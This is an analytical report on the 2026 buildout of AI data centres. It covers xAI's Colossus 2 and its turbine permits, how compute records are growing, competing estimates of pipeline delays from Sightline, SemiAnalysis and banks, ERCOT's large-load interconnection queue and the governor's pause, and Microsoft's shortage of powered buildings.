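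The exemption was also limited to 12 months. According to the complaint, the original turbines were installed between 1 August and 18 December 2025, so any still there will have passed that limit by 18 December 2026.

In March 2026 the regulator approved 41 permanent turbines with about 1.2 GW of capacity, and the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed the permit in April. None of the turbines was in place by mid-May. All 41 would support only about 890 MW of IT power, well below the site's present capacity. xAI has ordered another 1.9 GW of large turbines from the Korean manufacturer Doosan, enough to cover the gap. Until the permanent turbines or a grid connection is ready, a court order against the temporary turbines could shut down most or all of the largest known AI data centre.

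### Why the record for compute grows faster than the record for power

The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* separately reports that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or about 2.3× a year. Computing capacity equals power multiplied by compute per watt, so compute per watt must have grown about 1.4× a year. This agrees with Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year.

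The two Memphis sites show the same split:

| | Colossus 1, September 2024 | Colossus 2, end of November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 100,000 H100e | 1,475,000 H100e | 14.8× |
| IT power | 139 MW | 1,246 MW | 9.0× |
| Compute per megawatt | 720 H100e | 1,180 H100e | 1.6× |

Efficiency improves in steps, when a new generation of chips arrives. Nearly all of the 1.6-fold gain came with the switch from the H100 to Blackwell. Colossus 2 has had almost the same compute per megawatt since its first cluster started in October 2025.

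The trend in compute is based on only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI randomly varied their sizes and dates to reflect the likely errors, most of the growth rates were between 2.3× and 5.1× a year. The low end equals the growth rate for power, so these sites alone do not prove that record compute and record power grow at different rates. Epoch AI derives the compute of most sites from their power, so its assumptions about chips also create some of the difference. The steady improvement in chip efficiency is better evidence that the difference is real.

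The largest site's share of the world's stock of chips has also grown, from about 2% in September 2024 (Colossus 1) to about 3.5% in mid-2026 (Colossus 2). But SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so one training run may get only part of it.

### When a larger site will open

In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no data centre to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. At the end of November this still held, and the main rivals had fallen behind their June projections:

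| Site | Projection in June 2026 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 million H100e in October 2026 | 770,000 H100e at the end of November |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 820,000 H100e in June 2026 | Reached in October |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million H100e in November 2027 | Final size cut to 2.25 million H100e |

Colossus 2 has grown by a third since June. If it reaches 1.82 million H100e in February 2027, Google's Goodnight site, which Epoch AI expected to have 2.0 million in October 2027, would be only about 10% larger, and the revised Cedar Rapids would be about 23% larger. Both differences are within the usual margin of error for estimates of a site's computing capacity.

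The first clearly larger site may therefore be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100e in January 2028. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects 1,632 MW of IT power there, only 7% more than the 1,531 MW planned for Colossus 2. If both projections are right, Hyperion will have twice the computing capacity of Colossus 2, almost entirely because its chips do more arithmetic per watt.

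## The 2026 pipeline: how much of it is being built

Epoch AI's forecasts cover only sites already under construction, so they leave out the projects most likely to fail. Trackers of announced projects include them, and the best-known of these trackers is from Sightline Climate, which sells data on energy projects. In February 2026 its database held 190 GW of announced data-centre capacity, and the company expected 30 to 50% of the capacity due that year to be late. By April, news outlets were reporting that half of the US data centres planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation.

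### What Sightline counted

The 190 GW came from 777 projects around the world, all announced since 2024 and all larger than 50 MW, according to Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*. Only about 8% of that capacity was due in 2026:

| Sightline's count, February 2026 | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Due in 2026 (about 140 projects) | At least 16 GW |
| Of which under construction | About 5 GW |
| Of which announced only | About 11 GW |

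Wang does not define "under construction". She writes that the 11 GW has "no visible construction progress", while Sightline's press release describes it as having passed no further milestones. The press release suggests that a project's status depends on the milestones Sightline has recorded, such as permits, and that nobody inspected every site. A project whose owner publishes little could therefore remain in the "announced" group while it is being built. Many owners publish little. Amazon, Meta and the Stargate partners don't share their timelines, according to Latitude Media (2026).

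Sightline's forecast that 30 to 50% of the 16 GW will be late is hard to reconcile with its own finding that 11 GW had no construction under way in late February. Wang gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months, so those sites should not open by December, which would make 69% of the capacity late. For the forecast to hold, 8 to 11 GW would have to open by then, including 3 to 6 GW from sites where Sightline saw no work. Either the forecast was too optimistic, or Sightline suspected that more was under construction than it had recorded.

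The forecast is based on 2025, when, by Wang's account, 26% of expected capacity slipped, and another 10% of projects moved their opening dates without much notice. OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) instead quotes Sightline applying the 26% to 110 projects. The share of projects and the share of capacity could differ a lot, because a few very large sites hold much of the capacity. Wang expected 2026 to be worse because developers had planned the 2025 projects two or three years earlier, before demand surged and equipment and labour became scarce. That is reasonable, but how much worse 2026 would be is a matter of judgement.

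Sightline Climate's database had also grown quickly. In June 2025 it covered 294 projects totalling 73.6 GW. Of these, 105 projects totalling 8.9 GW were due by the end of 2026, and 47 were under construction. Eight months later the database listed 16 GW due in 2026 alone, so at least 7 GW of that must have been added after June 2025. Those projects could credibly open in 2026 only if construction had already begun or was about to.

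At the pessimistic end of the forecast, half of the 16 GW would be late and 8 GW would still open in 2026, which would be a record. The highest total so far is the nearly 6 GW that opened in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

### How the global and US figures got mixed up

Bloomberg's article of 1 April used separate Sightline figures for the United States. According to Futurism's *Cancel Culture* (2026), these showed 12 GW due in 2026, a third of it under construction. For 2027, Sightline listed 21.5 GW as announced and 6.3 GW as under construction.

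Other outlets merged the two sets. TechSpot (2026) presents the 140 projects and 16 GW as American and says 30 to 50% will be "delayed or canceled", though Sightline forecast only delays. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, had already written on the day of publication that some of the late projects might never open. In July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, attributed the same 777 projects, 190 GW and 5 GW to a firm called Currence. The numbers and some of the wording match Sightline's exactly, so his article is not an independent estimate.

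The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that developers added 25 GW to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter (Munis, 2026). This finding is also easy to confuse with these, but a drop in new announcements has almost no bearing on what opens in 2026. Wood Mackenzie also found that only 33% of 241 GW of disclosed capacity was under active development, which is a closer measure of how much is being built (CleanTechnica's *Good News*, 2026).

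### SemiAnalysis's reply

In a rebuttal published by SemiAnalysis in June, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that Sightline's figures are wrong by multiples because it misses most of the sites under construction. They find such sites with a computer-vision model trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images. By their count, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction in data centres they were building for themselves. Other developers were building many more gigawatts, partly to lease to the same hyperscalers.

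If Sightline mainly tracks large, publicly announced projects, its sample is biased towards late ones. New, inexperienced developers tend to announce enormous campuses, and those projects are the most likely to slip. The "half is late" figure would then describe the weakest part of the pipeline.

Knuhtsen and colleagues also think that most of the capacity in the "announced" group never belonged in a 2026 schedule. Getting from buying land to opening a data centre can take more than four years. They take a project seriously once it has at least two of land, a defined source of power and permits. SemiAnalysis puts most of the others in 2028 or later, and leaves out the least likely. As a result, its forecast of what hyperscalers in North America would have built for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in the six months when talk of delays spread, and its forecast for leased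 data centres changed by less than 5%.

The comparison with two hyperscalers is less decisive than it sounds. Sightline's 5 GW covers only sites due in 2026, and Sightline counted another 6.3 GW under construction in the United States for 2027. SemiAnalysis does not say that its count is limited to 2026 sites, and it counted about four months later. It disputes the denominator, but its satellite evidence concerns the numerator, which is the capacity under construction.

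The investment bank Jefferies found that 12 GW of the 24 GW due in the United States in 2026 was under construction, according to The Register's report on the bank's June research note. That is about three times Sightline's comparable US figure. New starts between February and June can't explain much of the difference, because few sites begun that late could open the same year. Jefferies also counted more capacity becoming operational in 2025, at 8.9 GW according to Asianet Newsable's *Data centre demand far outpaces supply amid AI acceleration*, compared with Sightline's nearly 6 GW.

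SemiAnalysis is therefore probably right that Sightline missed a lot of construction. But Jefferies also counts twice as much capacity due as Sightline does, so the share under construction rises only from a third in Sightline's figures to half in Jefferies'. Even by Jefferies' count, half of the capacity due is not under construction.

SemiAnalysis's forecasts hardly changed, but only the year-end total can show whether they are accurate. SemiAnalysis advertises its data-centre model throughout the article, and Sightline sells its database to utilities and energy companies such as EDF and NextEra, so each benefits if customers distrust the other's numbers. SemiAnalysis calls the rival estimates "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model produced them with little checking, but gives no evidence that Sightline works this way.

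### Late, cancelled or never firm

Three projects in Texas show how capacity that was never firmly committed gets into a schedule. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but SemiAnalysis found no sign of construction in satellite images. In June 2025 APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus with a first phase in early 2026, although it was still looking for a developer and customers. Cloudburst planned 50 MW of a 1.2 GW site in San Marcos for 2026, but some public estimates list the full 1.2 GW for that year.

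Other projects are real but late. Nebius, a cloud company, was due to have 100 MW at a New Jersey campus by the end of 2025. It had roughly 25 MW by then, because suppliers delivered late and installing the cooling took longer than putting up the building shell. The first 50 MW was complete in January or February 2026. The 50 MW building took only 10 or 11 months, which is fast for the industry, even though a tracker would record a large miss.

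Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner, had a similar problem in Denton, Texas. It had promised its customer CoreWeave 250 MW across several sites by the end of 2025, but fell behind and blamed weather and construction problems. Epoch AI estimates that Denton had about 40,000 H100e at the end of December and 130,000 by late February, so most of that capacity was a few months late.

Sightline had counted only nine outright cancellations by February, against 777 active projects. The true number is probably higher, because developers often withdraw a proposal before a public vote and try again in another county. A lost tenant can also look like a cancellation. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, gave up the Abilene expansion after financing disputes and changes in OpenAI's forecasts of its needs, according to Sightline Climate's newsletter, but Microsoft then took it over.

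For the growth of the whole stock, lateness does much less damage than cancellation. If late sites all open exactly one year after they were due:

*capacity opened in a year = capacity due × (1 − late share + late share ÷ yearly growth of the schedule)*

Sightline's figures imply that the capacity due to open roughly doubled, from about 8 GW in 2025 to 16 GW in 2026. If it keeps doubling and 26% always opens a year late, the capacity that opens each year is 87% of the capacity due that year. If 50% always opens a year late, it is 75%. In both cases, the capacity that opens doubles every year, and that growth rate changes only when the late share does. If the late share rises from 26% to 50%, the capacity that opens grows about 1.4-fold in the first year and 2.4-fold in the next, when the delayed sites open.

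### Other estimates of the gap

Several banks and researchers have published their own estimates, which cover different periods and count different things. The CNN reporter David Goldman collected most of them in August 2026 in *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*.

| Estimate by | Capacity covered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferies | US, due in 2026 | Half under construction |
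| Jefferies | US, due in 2027 and 2028 | Up to 80% without substantial construction |
| Goldman Sachs | Scheduled in the past | About 72% opened on time |
| Goldman Sachs | AI capacity due by 2028 | About half expected on time |
| JPMorgan | Due in 2027 | About 60% not yet begun |
| Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh | 565 GW now planned | 180 GW expected within ten years |

Delays in 2025 were ordinary by the standard of Goldman Sachs's historical figure. If 72% of capacity normally opens on time, 28% is normally late, which is slightly more than the 26% that Sightline found for 2025. The property firm JLL found in its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) that over half of projects faced delays in 2025. Both findings can be true, because a project can lose months at one stage and recover them later, and a count of projects gives a small building the same weight as a gigawatt campus.

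JPMorgan's 60% is the most worrying of these figures for 2027. If construction takes 18 to 24 months, as the CNN article reports, a site not begun by August 2026 would open in February 2028 at the earliest. If it takes 12 to 18 months, as Sightline estimates, some could still open in late 2027. ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* (2026) reports that Jefferies considers 15 to 20 GW a year more realistic for the United States than 40 GW, and suspects double counting in the plans.

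SemiAnalysis expects far more, forecasting that 43 GW will open in 2027. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) responds to an investor who thought only about 25 GW would open that year. It identifies 40 campuses due in 2027, totalling more than 24 GW, that are in an advanced stage of construction. Most have their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment in place. If SemiAnalysis's images are accurate, those sites alone nearly reach the investor's total. JPMorgan's finding could still be correct, since the plans for 2027 can include both 24 GW that is nearly finished and a much larger amount that nobody has begun.

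Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, considers two-thirds of the pipeline implausible, regardless of when it is due to open. Developers often apply in several regions at once and build only the most viable project, so much of the 565 GW is the same demand counted more than once. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) is somewhat less sceptical and expects over 100 GW of the more than 200 GW announced to open worldwide within five years.

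Counts of what is under construction vary even more:

| Count by | Date | Scope | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCI | December 2025 | World | Over 47 GW |
| Sightline | February 2026 | World, over 50 MW, due in 2026 | About 5 GW |
| JLL | February 2026 | North America | 35 GW |
| Jefferies | June 2026 | US, due in 2026 | 12 GW |
| CBRE | First half of 2026 | Eight main North American markets | 7.5 GW |
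| JLL | August 2026 | North America | 66 GW |

The MSCI figure is from MSCI's *The data center boom* (2025), and the CBRE figure is from Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*. Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the opening dates they include. JLL's total includes sites that will open in 2028, while Sightline's and Jefferies's figures stop at the end of 2026. CBRE's number is low because most construction has moved away from the established markets it covers.

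JLL's total nearly doubled in six months, from 35 GW (Pascus, 2026, *Texas Poised to Overtake Virginia as America’s Data Center Development Capital*) to 66 GW (Steele, 2026, *Data center demand exceeds expectations*). The later figure includes 28 GW that companies are building for their own use. Without it the total would be 38 GW, so JLL may have widened its definition. JLL also reports that tenants or owners have committed to 95% of the 66 GW, so a lack of customers should not delay these sites.

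### Why sites run late

A shortage of electrical equipment is the most widely reported cause of delay. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold out their main product lines for three to four years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. One small part can delay a whole transformer. Suppliers quote lead times of three to five years for the bushings of tap changers, the devices that adjust a transformer's voltage. Hitachi Energy's new factory in Virginia won't open until 2028.

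Sites with their own power plants avoid the wait for a grid connection, but they need turbines, and transformers to step up the generators' voltage. Waiting times for those transformers have tripled, according to JPMorgan, and GE Vernova's bookings for generating equipment have doubled to $200 billion. Fewer than 10% of the projects in Sightline's database plan to generate some or all of their power on site, but they account for nearly half of the capacity. A turbine shortage therefore threatens a few very large campuses more than the typical project.

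Labour is also short. The American Edge Project, a group that lobbies for data centres, says the planned construction would need 500,000 more electricians and 550,000 more plumbers. The group assumes that developers will build everything they propose, so its figures are probably much too high.

Large companies can get around some of these shortages. They order transformers before construction begins, pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue, and use prefabricated parts to reduce on-site work, and some buy Chinese equipment. This fits Wang's observation that smaller and newer developers have the most pronounced delays. But experienced developers can also fall behind schedule. QTS, a large developer that publishes the status of its projects, has announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024. About a quarter of that was still under construction in early 2026, despite promises to open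 it by the end of 2025.

Local opposition has had little effect on sites due in 2026. By April at least 12 states had bills to pause construction, but Maine's governor vetoed the best-known one, and developers had planned less than 5 MW in that state. Four Indiana counties that passed pauses had no data centres. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude from this that opposition mostly stops projects that existed only on paper.

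That argument has weakened since they made it. In July New York's governor imposed a one-year pause on state environmental permits for new data centres of 50 MW or more. CBRE now ranks community relations alongside power as a limit on development. In JLL's figures, 79% of Americans support US leadership in AI, but only 14% support a data centre in their own community. A pause on new permits affects sites that are years from opening, so most of its effect will come after 2026.

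Oracle's Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows how long permits and opposition can delay even a well-funded project. In June Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects no power there before 2029. The developer first applied to run two gas plants that it said would each emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the limit above which stricter rules apply. The state regulator calculated that they could emit up to 521 and 388 tons.

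Oracle withdrew those plans in April and switched to fuel cells, which emit far less but still need a new gas pipeline. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land. In May the federal energy regulator opened a full review of the route, which made the planned August start impossible. If SemiAnalysis is right, the campus will be completed later than the end of 2028, the date Epoch AI forecasts, however well construction goes.

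### What opened in 2026

Epoch AI's forecasts from around June 2026 can now be compared with its estimates for late November. These are the six sites that it expected to be the largest by then:

| Site | Projected capacity and date | Late November estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million H100e, 1 July | 1.11 million |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million H100e, 1 November | 1.02 million, of which 0.76 million confirmed |
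| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 million H100e, 1 October | 0.77 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 0.99 million H100e, 15 November | Probably below 0.64 million |
| New Carlisle | 0.82 million H100e, 21 June | 0.82 million, reached in October |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 0.74 million H100e, 14 June | 0.77 million |

Abilene was about on time if its last two buildings are running. Epoch AI's projections for the six sites add up to 5.65 million H100e. The share in place was 75% if we count only Abilene's confirmed buildings and nothing at Cedar Rapids, or 91% if we count all of Abilene and 0.64 million H100e at Cedar Rapids. This is much better than the forecasts for the whole pipeline would suggest, mainly because all six sites were already under construction when Epoch AI made its projections.

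In May, Epoch AI put Prometheus at 760,000 H100e. Its list of 27 November did not include Prometheus among the five largest sites, although the fifth, Google's Pryor site in Oklahoma, had only 637,000 H100e. A few days later, Epoch AI put Prometheus at 770,000 H100e. Large sites seldom shrink, so either the list was incomplete or Epoch AI had temporarily cut its estimate.

The absence from the list is therefore not evidence for or against a delay. The lack of growth since May could reflect one, because Epoch AI had expected 840,000 H100e in August and a million in October. However, a lower estimate for each building would produce the same total even if Meta had opened every building on schedule.

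Re-estimation also explains at least part of the shortfall at Cedar Rapids. Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's planned final size by 36%. If the same cut applied to the first stage, that stage would shrink from 990,000 to about 636,000 H100e, just too small for the top five. The projected opening date was only 12 days before the list, and Epoch AI allows for an error of six months either way for a site like this. None of the site was running in May. It could have opened on time at a smaller size, or not opened at all.

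Some sites grew more than expected. Epoch AI estimated Pryor at 310,000 H100e in May and projected no further growth, but by late November its estimate had doubled.

No published count yet covers everything that opened in 2026, but partial figures add up to about 6 GW, which is a lower limit. Four of the sites in the table, Colossus 2, Abilene (confirmed buildings only), New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta, added about 1.9 GW of IT power, or 2.5 GW of facility power, between the end of 2025 and late November 2026. JLL reports that developers completed over 2 GW around Dallas and 1.7 GW around Austin and San Antonio in the first half of the year.

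Some of the Texas capacity is in buildings too small for Sightline's database, and some may have opened before its February count. Even so, four sites and two local markets together total at least the 5 GW that Sightline saw under construction worldwide for the whole year, and roughly equal its total for 2025. The worldwide total very likely passed 8 GW, the amount that would have opened if half of Sightline's 16 GW had been late.

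## Texas: grid requests and approved connections

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state, and no large site can connect to that grid without its approval. ERCOT therefore has better information than outside trackers about which announced projects are real. Its reports list separately the capacity that customers have requested, the capacity they may switch on, and the power they have drawn. The reports cover "large loads", mostly sites of 75 MW or more. Data centres make up most of the requested capacity, and the rest includes cryptocurrency mines and factories.

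### From a request to power drawn

Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* quotes the latest full breakdown, from ERCOT's report for April 2026. The table's last row comes from ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), published in March. Each row includes the capacity that has moved to later steps.

| Step reached | Capacity | Share of previous step | Share of all requests |
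|---|---|---|---|
| Requested, through 2033 | 445.8 GW | | 100% |
| Studies submitted to ERCOT | 124.8 GW | 28% | 28% |
| Studies approved | 31.1 GW | 25% | 7% |
| Approved to energise | 9.1 GW | 29% | 2.0% |
| Drawn, by each site's all-time peak | 5.9 GW | 65% | 1.3% |
| Drawn, by each site's peak in one month | 3.9 GW | 66% | 0.9% |

The other 321 GW had no studies on file. That group also includes capacity that ERCOT reviewed and did not approve.

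The last two rows both measure power drawn and are easily confused. The 5.9 GW figure is the sum of the highest draw each site has ever reached, while the 3.9 GW figure is the sum of each site's highest draw in a single month. (ERCOT gives that month as March 2025 in a report dated March 2026, which is probably a misprint.) The sites' highest combined draw at any one moment was 3.8 GW, almost as much as the sum of their monthly peaks. The gap between 5.9 and 3.9 GW therefore comes mainly from sites that stayed below their records all month, perhaps because some crypto mines had cut back or closed.

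Most of the queue is too new to have progressed far, so the shares in the table are not success rates. The queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025). ERCOT's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026) reports that it grew by 178 GW between the end of 2025 and 26 March 2026.

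It is fairer to compare approvals with an older queue. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial tracker compiled from ERCOT's slides, puts the queue at 38.1 GW in September 2022. The 9.1 GW approved by April 2026, three and a half years later, equals 24% of that queue. The share of the 2022 queue that was approved is lower, since some of the approved sites must have applied later. Today's applicants may do better or worse than those of 2022, but 24% is a more useful benchmark than 2%.

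### How a large site gets connected

A developer applies to the company that owns the transmission lines in the area. Until July 2026 that company studied each request separately. It checked whether lines and transformers would overload, whether equipment could withstand a short circuit, and whether the grid would stay stable after a sudden disturbance, such as a large site disconnecting. ERCOT then reviewed the study and any network upgrades the site needed.

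The developer must also sign an agreement with the transmission company, provide financial security and pay for equipment. ERCOT includes the site in a quarterly stability assessment. Even then, the site cannot switch on until ERCOT approves a separate energisation request, which has a form on ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page.

Under the old process, studies could go on for years. Vegas (2026) described a "restudy loop" in an April *ERCOT Update* to a Texas Senate committee. Projects had no reserved capacity until they were energised, so a new request in the same part of the network invalidated the earlier results, and ERCOT could restudy the same project repeatedly.

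ERCOT is now replacing this process with batch studies, which assess many sites together and reserve capacity for them. Mondaq's *ERCOT's Proposed "Batch Zero" Process* (2026) describes how the first study, Batch Zero, divides projects into three groups. "Base load" is already energised or mature enough to need no further study. "Studied load" has met some conditions but must wait for the study to allocate it capacity. All other projects must wait for a later batch.

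A studied project that filed its papers by July 2026 should learn its allocation for 2028 to 2032 in April 2027. It would wait at least a year and a half for power and could wait more than five years. ERCOT plans to take applications for the next batch in summer 2027 and publish the transmission plan that autumn, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). Developers can build a gigawatt-scale site in about two years, so the grid connection can easily take longer than construction.

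Under the old process, a study request cost $14,000, according to Compute Law Blog. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $30 billion. Developers could therefore hold a place in the queue for a tiny fraction of the project's price and decide later whether to build.

### Why the queue overstates demand, and what it leaves out

Many requests come from developers who have no financing and no committed tenant. Both ERCOT and data-centre representatives expect many of these projects to fail, according to HPPR's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). Blockspace's *ERCOT confronts AI boom with grid overhaul in 2026* reports that some capacity also appears more than once because the same company files with several utilities.

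The timing suggests that the rules themselves attracted many of the requests. ERCOT received 198 new requests in the first quarter of 2026, while it was preparing to move to batches. In March it was still processing 137 recent submissions totalling about 140 GW, or roughly a gigawatt each. Few developers can have planned and financed a site the size of Stargate Abilene in those months. But a developer who missed the Batch Zero deadline would have to wait for the next batch, so it made sense to apply early.

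The queue had reached 474 GW by June 2026, about 90% of it data centres (Vegas, *ERCOT Update*, July 2026). At $30 billion per gigawatt, those data centres would cost nearly $13 trillion, or about 25 times the money pledged for Stargate. This is an upper estimate because not all of them would hold AI chips, but even half that cost would be implausible.

These requests also distort ERCOT's planning. In April, its preliminary forecast for future peak demand was 367,790 MW, about four times the record of 91,089 MW set in July. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that ERCOT does not believe the forecast, because it includes premature requests.

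The queue also leaves out some real demand. Sites that generate all their own power and have no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's process, as do sites in the roughly 50 Texas counties that ERCOT does not serve. Projects that plan on-site power account for nearly half of all capacity in Sightline's database, though many of them will also want a grid connection.

A site with its own power plant can still be in the queue. The energy company NRG plans a 1.2 GW gas plant to supply a Texas data centre, and ERCOT has conditionally included the project in Batch Zero as studied load, according to BIC Magazine's *NRG’s 1.2 GW Texas generation project advances through ERCOT’s batch zero process* (2026).

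The omissions matter little for the 474 GW, which would be far too high even if they were included. But a single off-grid campus of one gigawatt would raise the 5.9 GW of power drawn by 17%.

### Rules against speculative requests

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025 to tighten the grid-connection process for sites of 75 MW or more. Developers must show that they control the land and make a financial commitment before ERCOT studies a project, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). They must also disclose any similar requests elsewhere in Texas. This should expose duplicates within the state, but developers don't have to disclose requests in other states.

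The state's Public Utility Commission, which oversees ERCOT, has been writing detailed rules to implement the law. In March 2026 it proposed a security deposit of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW site, and study fees of at least $100,000, or $300,000 for sites of 250 MW or more. A developer who withdrew would get back only 20% of what remained of the deposit after paying the utility's costs, a loss of at least $40 million for a 1 GW site. Developers and legislators have objected to the 20% limit, and the commission may raise it, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

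Batch Zero already required the deposit of $50,000 per megawatt from most projects by 24 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). It also required an existing study and a technical model of how the site would behave on the grid. ERCOT sorted the projects twice after that date. The July figures, from Vegas, are preliminary and based only on the studies and models, because ERCOT had not yet reviewed the other application papers. The September figures are from National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. If ERCOT had checked the deposits by then, the difference between the two sets of figures gives a rough idea of the deposits' effect.

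| Group | 28 July 2026 (preliminary) | September 2026 (conditional) |
|---|---|---|
| Base load | 65 GW, 150 projects | 66.4 GW, 204 projects |
| Base or studied, undecided | 25 GW, 49 projects | |
| Studied load | 114 GW, 127 projects | 127.9 GW, 158 projects |
| Excluded | 294 GW, 362 projects | 302.2 GW, 373 projects |

The requirement for a study and a model excluded about 60% of the capacity. The deposit seems to have removed much less, because the capacity still in Batch Zero fell by only about 5% between the two dates, though the number of accepted projects rose, so the two lists are not strictly comparable. Some developers may have skipped the technical model because they did not intend to pay the deposit, which would make the deposit's effect look too small. But a $50 million deposit is under 0.2% of the cost of a gigawatt site, and a developer who hopes to sell a site with guaranteed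 power to a hyperscaler could consider it worth the risk.

The queue still more than doubled in the year after Senate Bill 6 took effect, and the excluded projects can apply again for the next batch. So far, the conditions have determined which projects are studied first.

On the shorter list, the 66.4 GW of base load alone equals 73% of the grid's record peak, and base and studied load together are more than twice that peak. ERCOT's next check is stricter than a deposit, because developers must produce documents such as equipment purchase orders, land agreements, construction contracts and agreements with the companies that will use the site.

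(Press reports often mention "1,800 projects" in the queue, while ERCOT sorted 735. The larger number is a count of requests, and one project may have made several.)

### The pause since August 2026

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the commission to audit the data centres in the queue and let none advance until the audit was complete. In his letter, which POWER quotes, he pointed out that the queue was more than five times the record peak. He also complained that some data centres had not answered a state survey of their water and power use.

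The letter covered data centres of every size. ERCOT applied it more narrowly, and stopped approving energisation only for data centres and crypto mines of 75 MW or more (ERCOT, 2026). It also put Batch Zero on hold. Factories and smaller data centres can still connect. Sites that are outside ERCOT's region or rely wholly on their own power are probably exempt too.

Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* describes two audits that ERCOT is carrying out. The first checks the claims developers made to qualify their projects for Batch Zero, and ERCOT will remove a project if a claim was materially false or the developer does not reply. The second collects information, including subsidies, water use and ownership, from data centres and crypto mines of 25 MW or more that have not yet been energised.

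The pause also stopped projects that were nearly ready. Seventeen large loads totalling about 6.6 GW had passed the stability assessment and were waiting for approval (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). That is equal to nearly three-quarters of all the capacity ERCOT had approved to energise by April. Before the pause, ERCOT expected about 3.9 GW of large loads to energise in the last quarter of 2026 (Billo, 2026, *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update*).

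Stargate Abilene may be affected. Its six confirmed buildings need up to 880 MW, while the old substation and the gas plant supply about 560 MW. Unless the buildings run well below their maximum, ERCOT must have approved at least part of the new supply before August. ERCOT publishes only totals, so it is unknown whether any such approval covers the last two buildings.

In September Abbott also paused environmental permits for data centres. The pause ended in mid-November, after his office told the environmental regulator that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reported that the audit was complete, but ERCOT was still working on it. An environmental permit allows construction or emissions, not connection to the grid.

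ERCOT had published no findings by the end of November. It has said only that 93% of 465 projects answered its questions on community impacts, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. As of 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the commission plans to discuss them a week later.

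The pause could continue after the audit ends. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the election on 3 November and takes office in January, has promised to block data-centre approvals until the legislature passes stricter laws.

Developers in Texas face the risk that one letter from the governor stops every approval at once. No single governor could do this across PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states. ERCOT's grid lies wholly within Texas, so the state commission regulates it, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates PJM. In June 2026 the federal commission found most grid operators' rules for large loads inadequate and told them to write new ones, according to Utility Dive. Texas was ahead of them with batch studies for large loads.

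## Microsoft: chips delivered before power is ready

In late 2025, Microsoft had chips it could not run because the buildings for them did not yet have power. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the problem on the BG2 podcast, alongside OpenAI's Sam Altman. According to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he was asked how likely a surplus of computing power was in the next two to three years. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had called excess compute "non existent" over that period, Wccftech reports. Nadella replied that the biggest issue was power, and that a company could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", which he said was his problem at the time.

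Nadella complained of a shortage of "warm shells", which are empty buildings with power and other services already in place. This is more specific than the lack of electricity described in the Tom's Hardware headline. Chips need both a finished building and a live power supply, so spare electricity in the region is not enough. Nadella gave no number, so his remark is good evidence that idle chips existed but not that there were many of them.

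### A shortage with a moving end date

*Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings* (Foley, 2025) reported in October 2025 that Microsoft's executives expected cloud capacity to stay short until at least June 2026. On its April 2026 earnings call, the company extended this to at least the end of the year (Microsoft, 2026). Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply (Mint, *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*).

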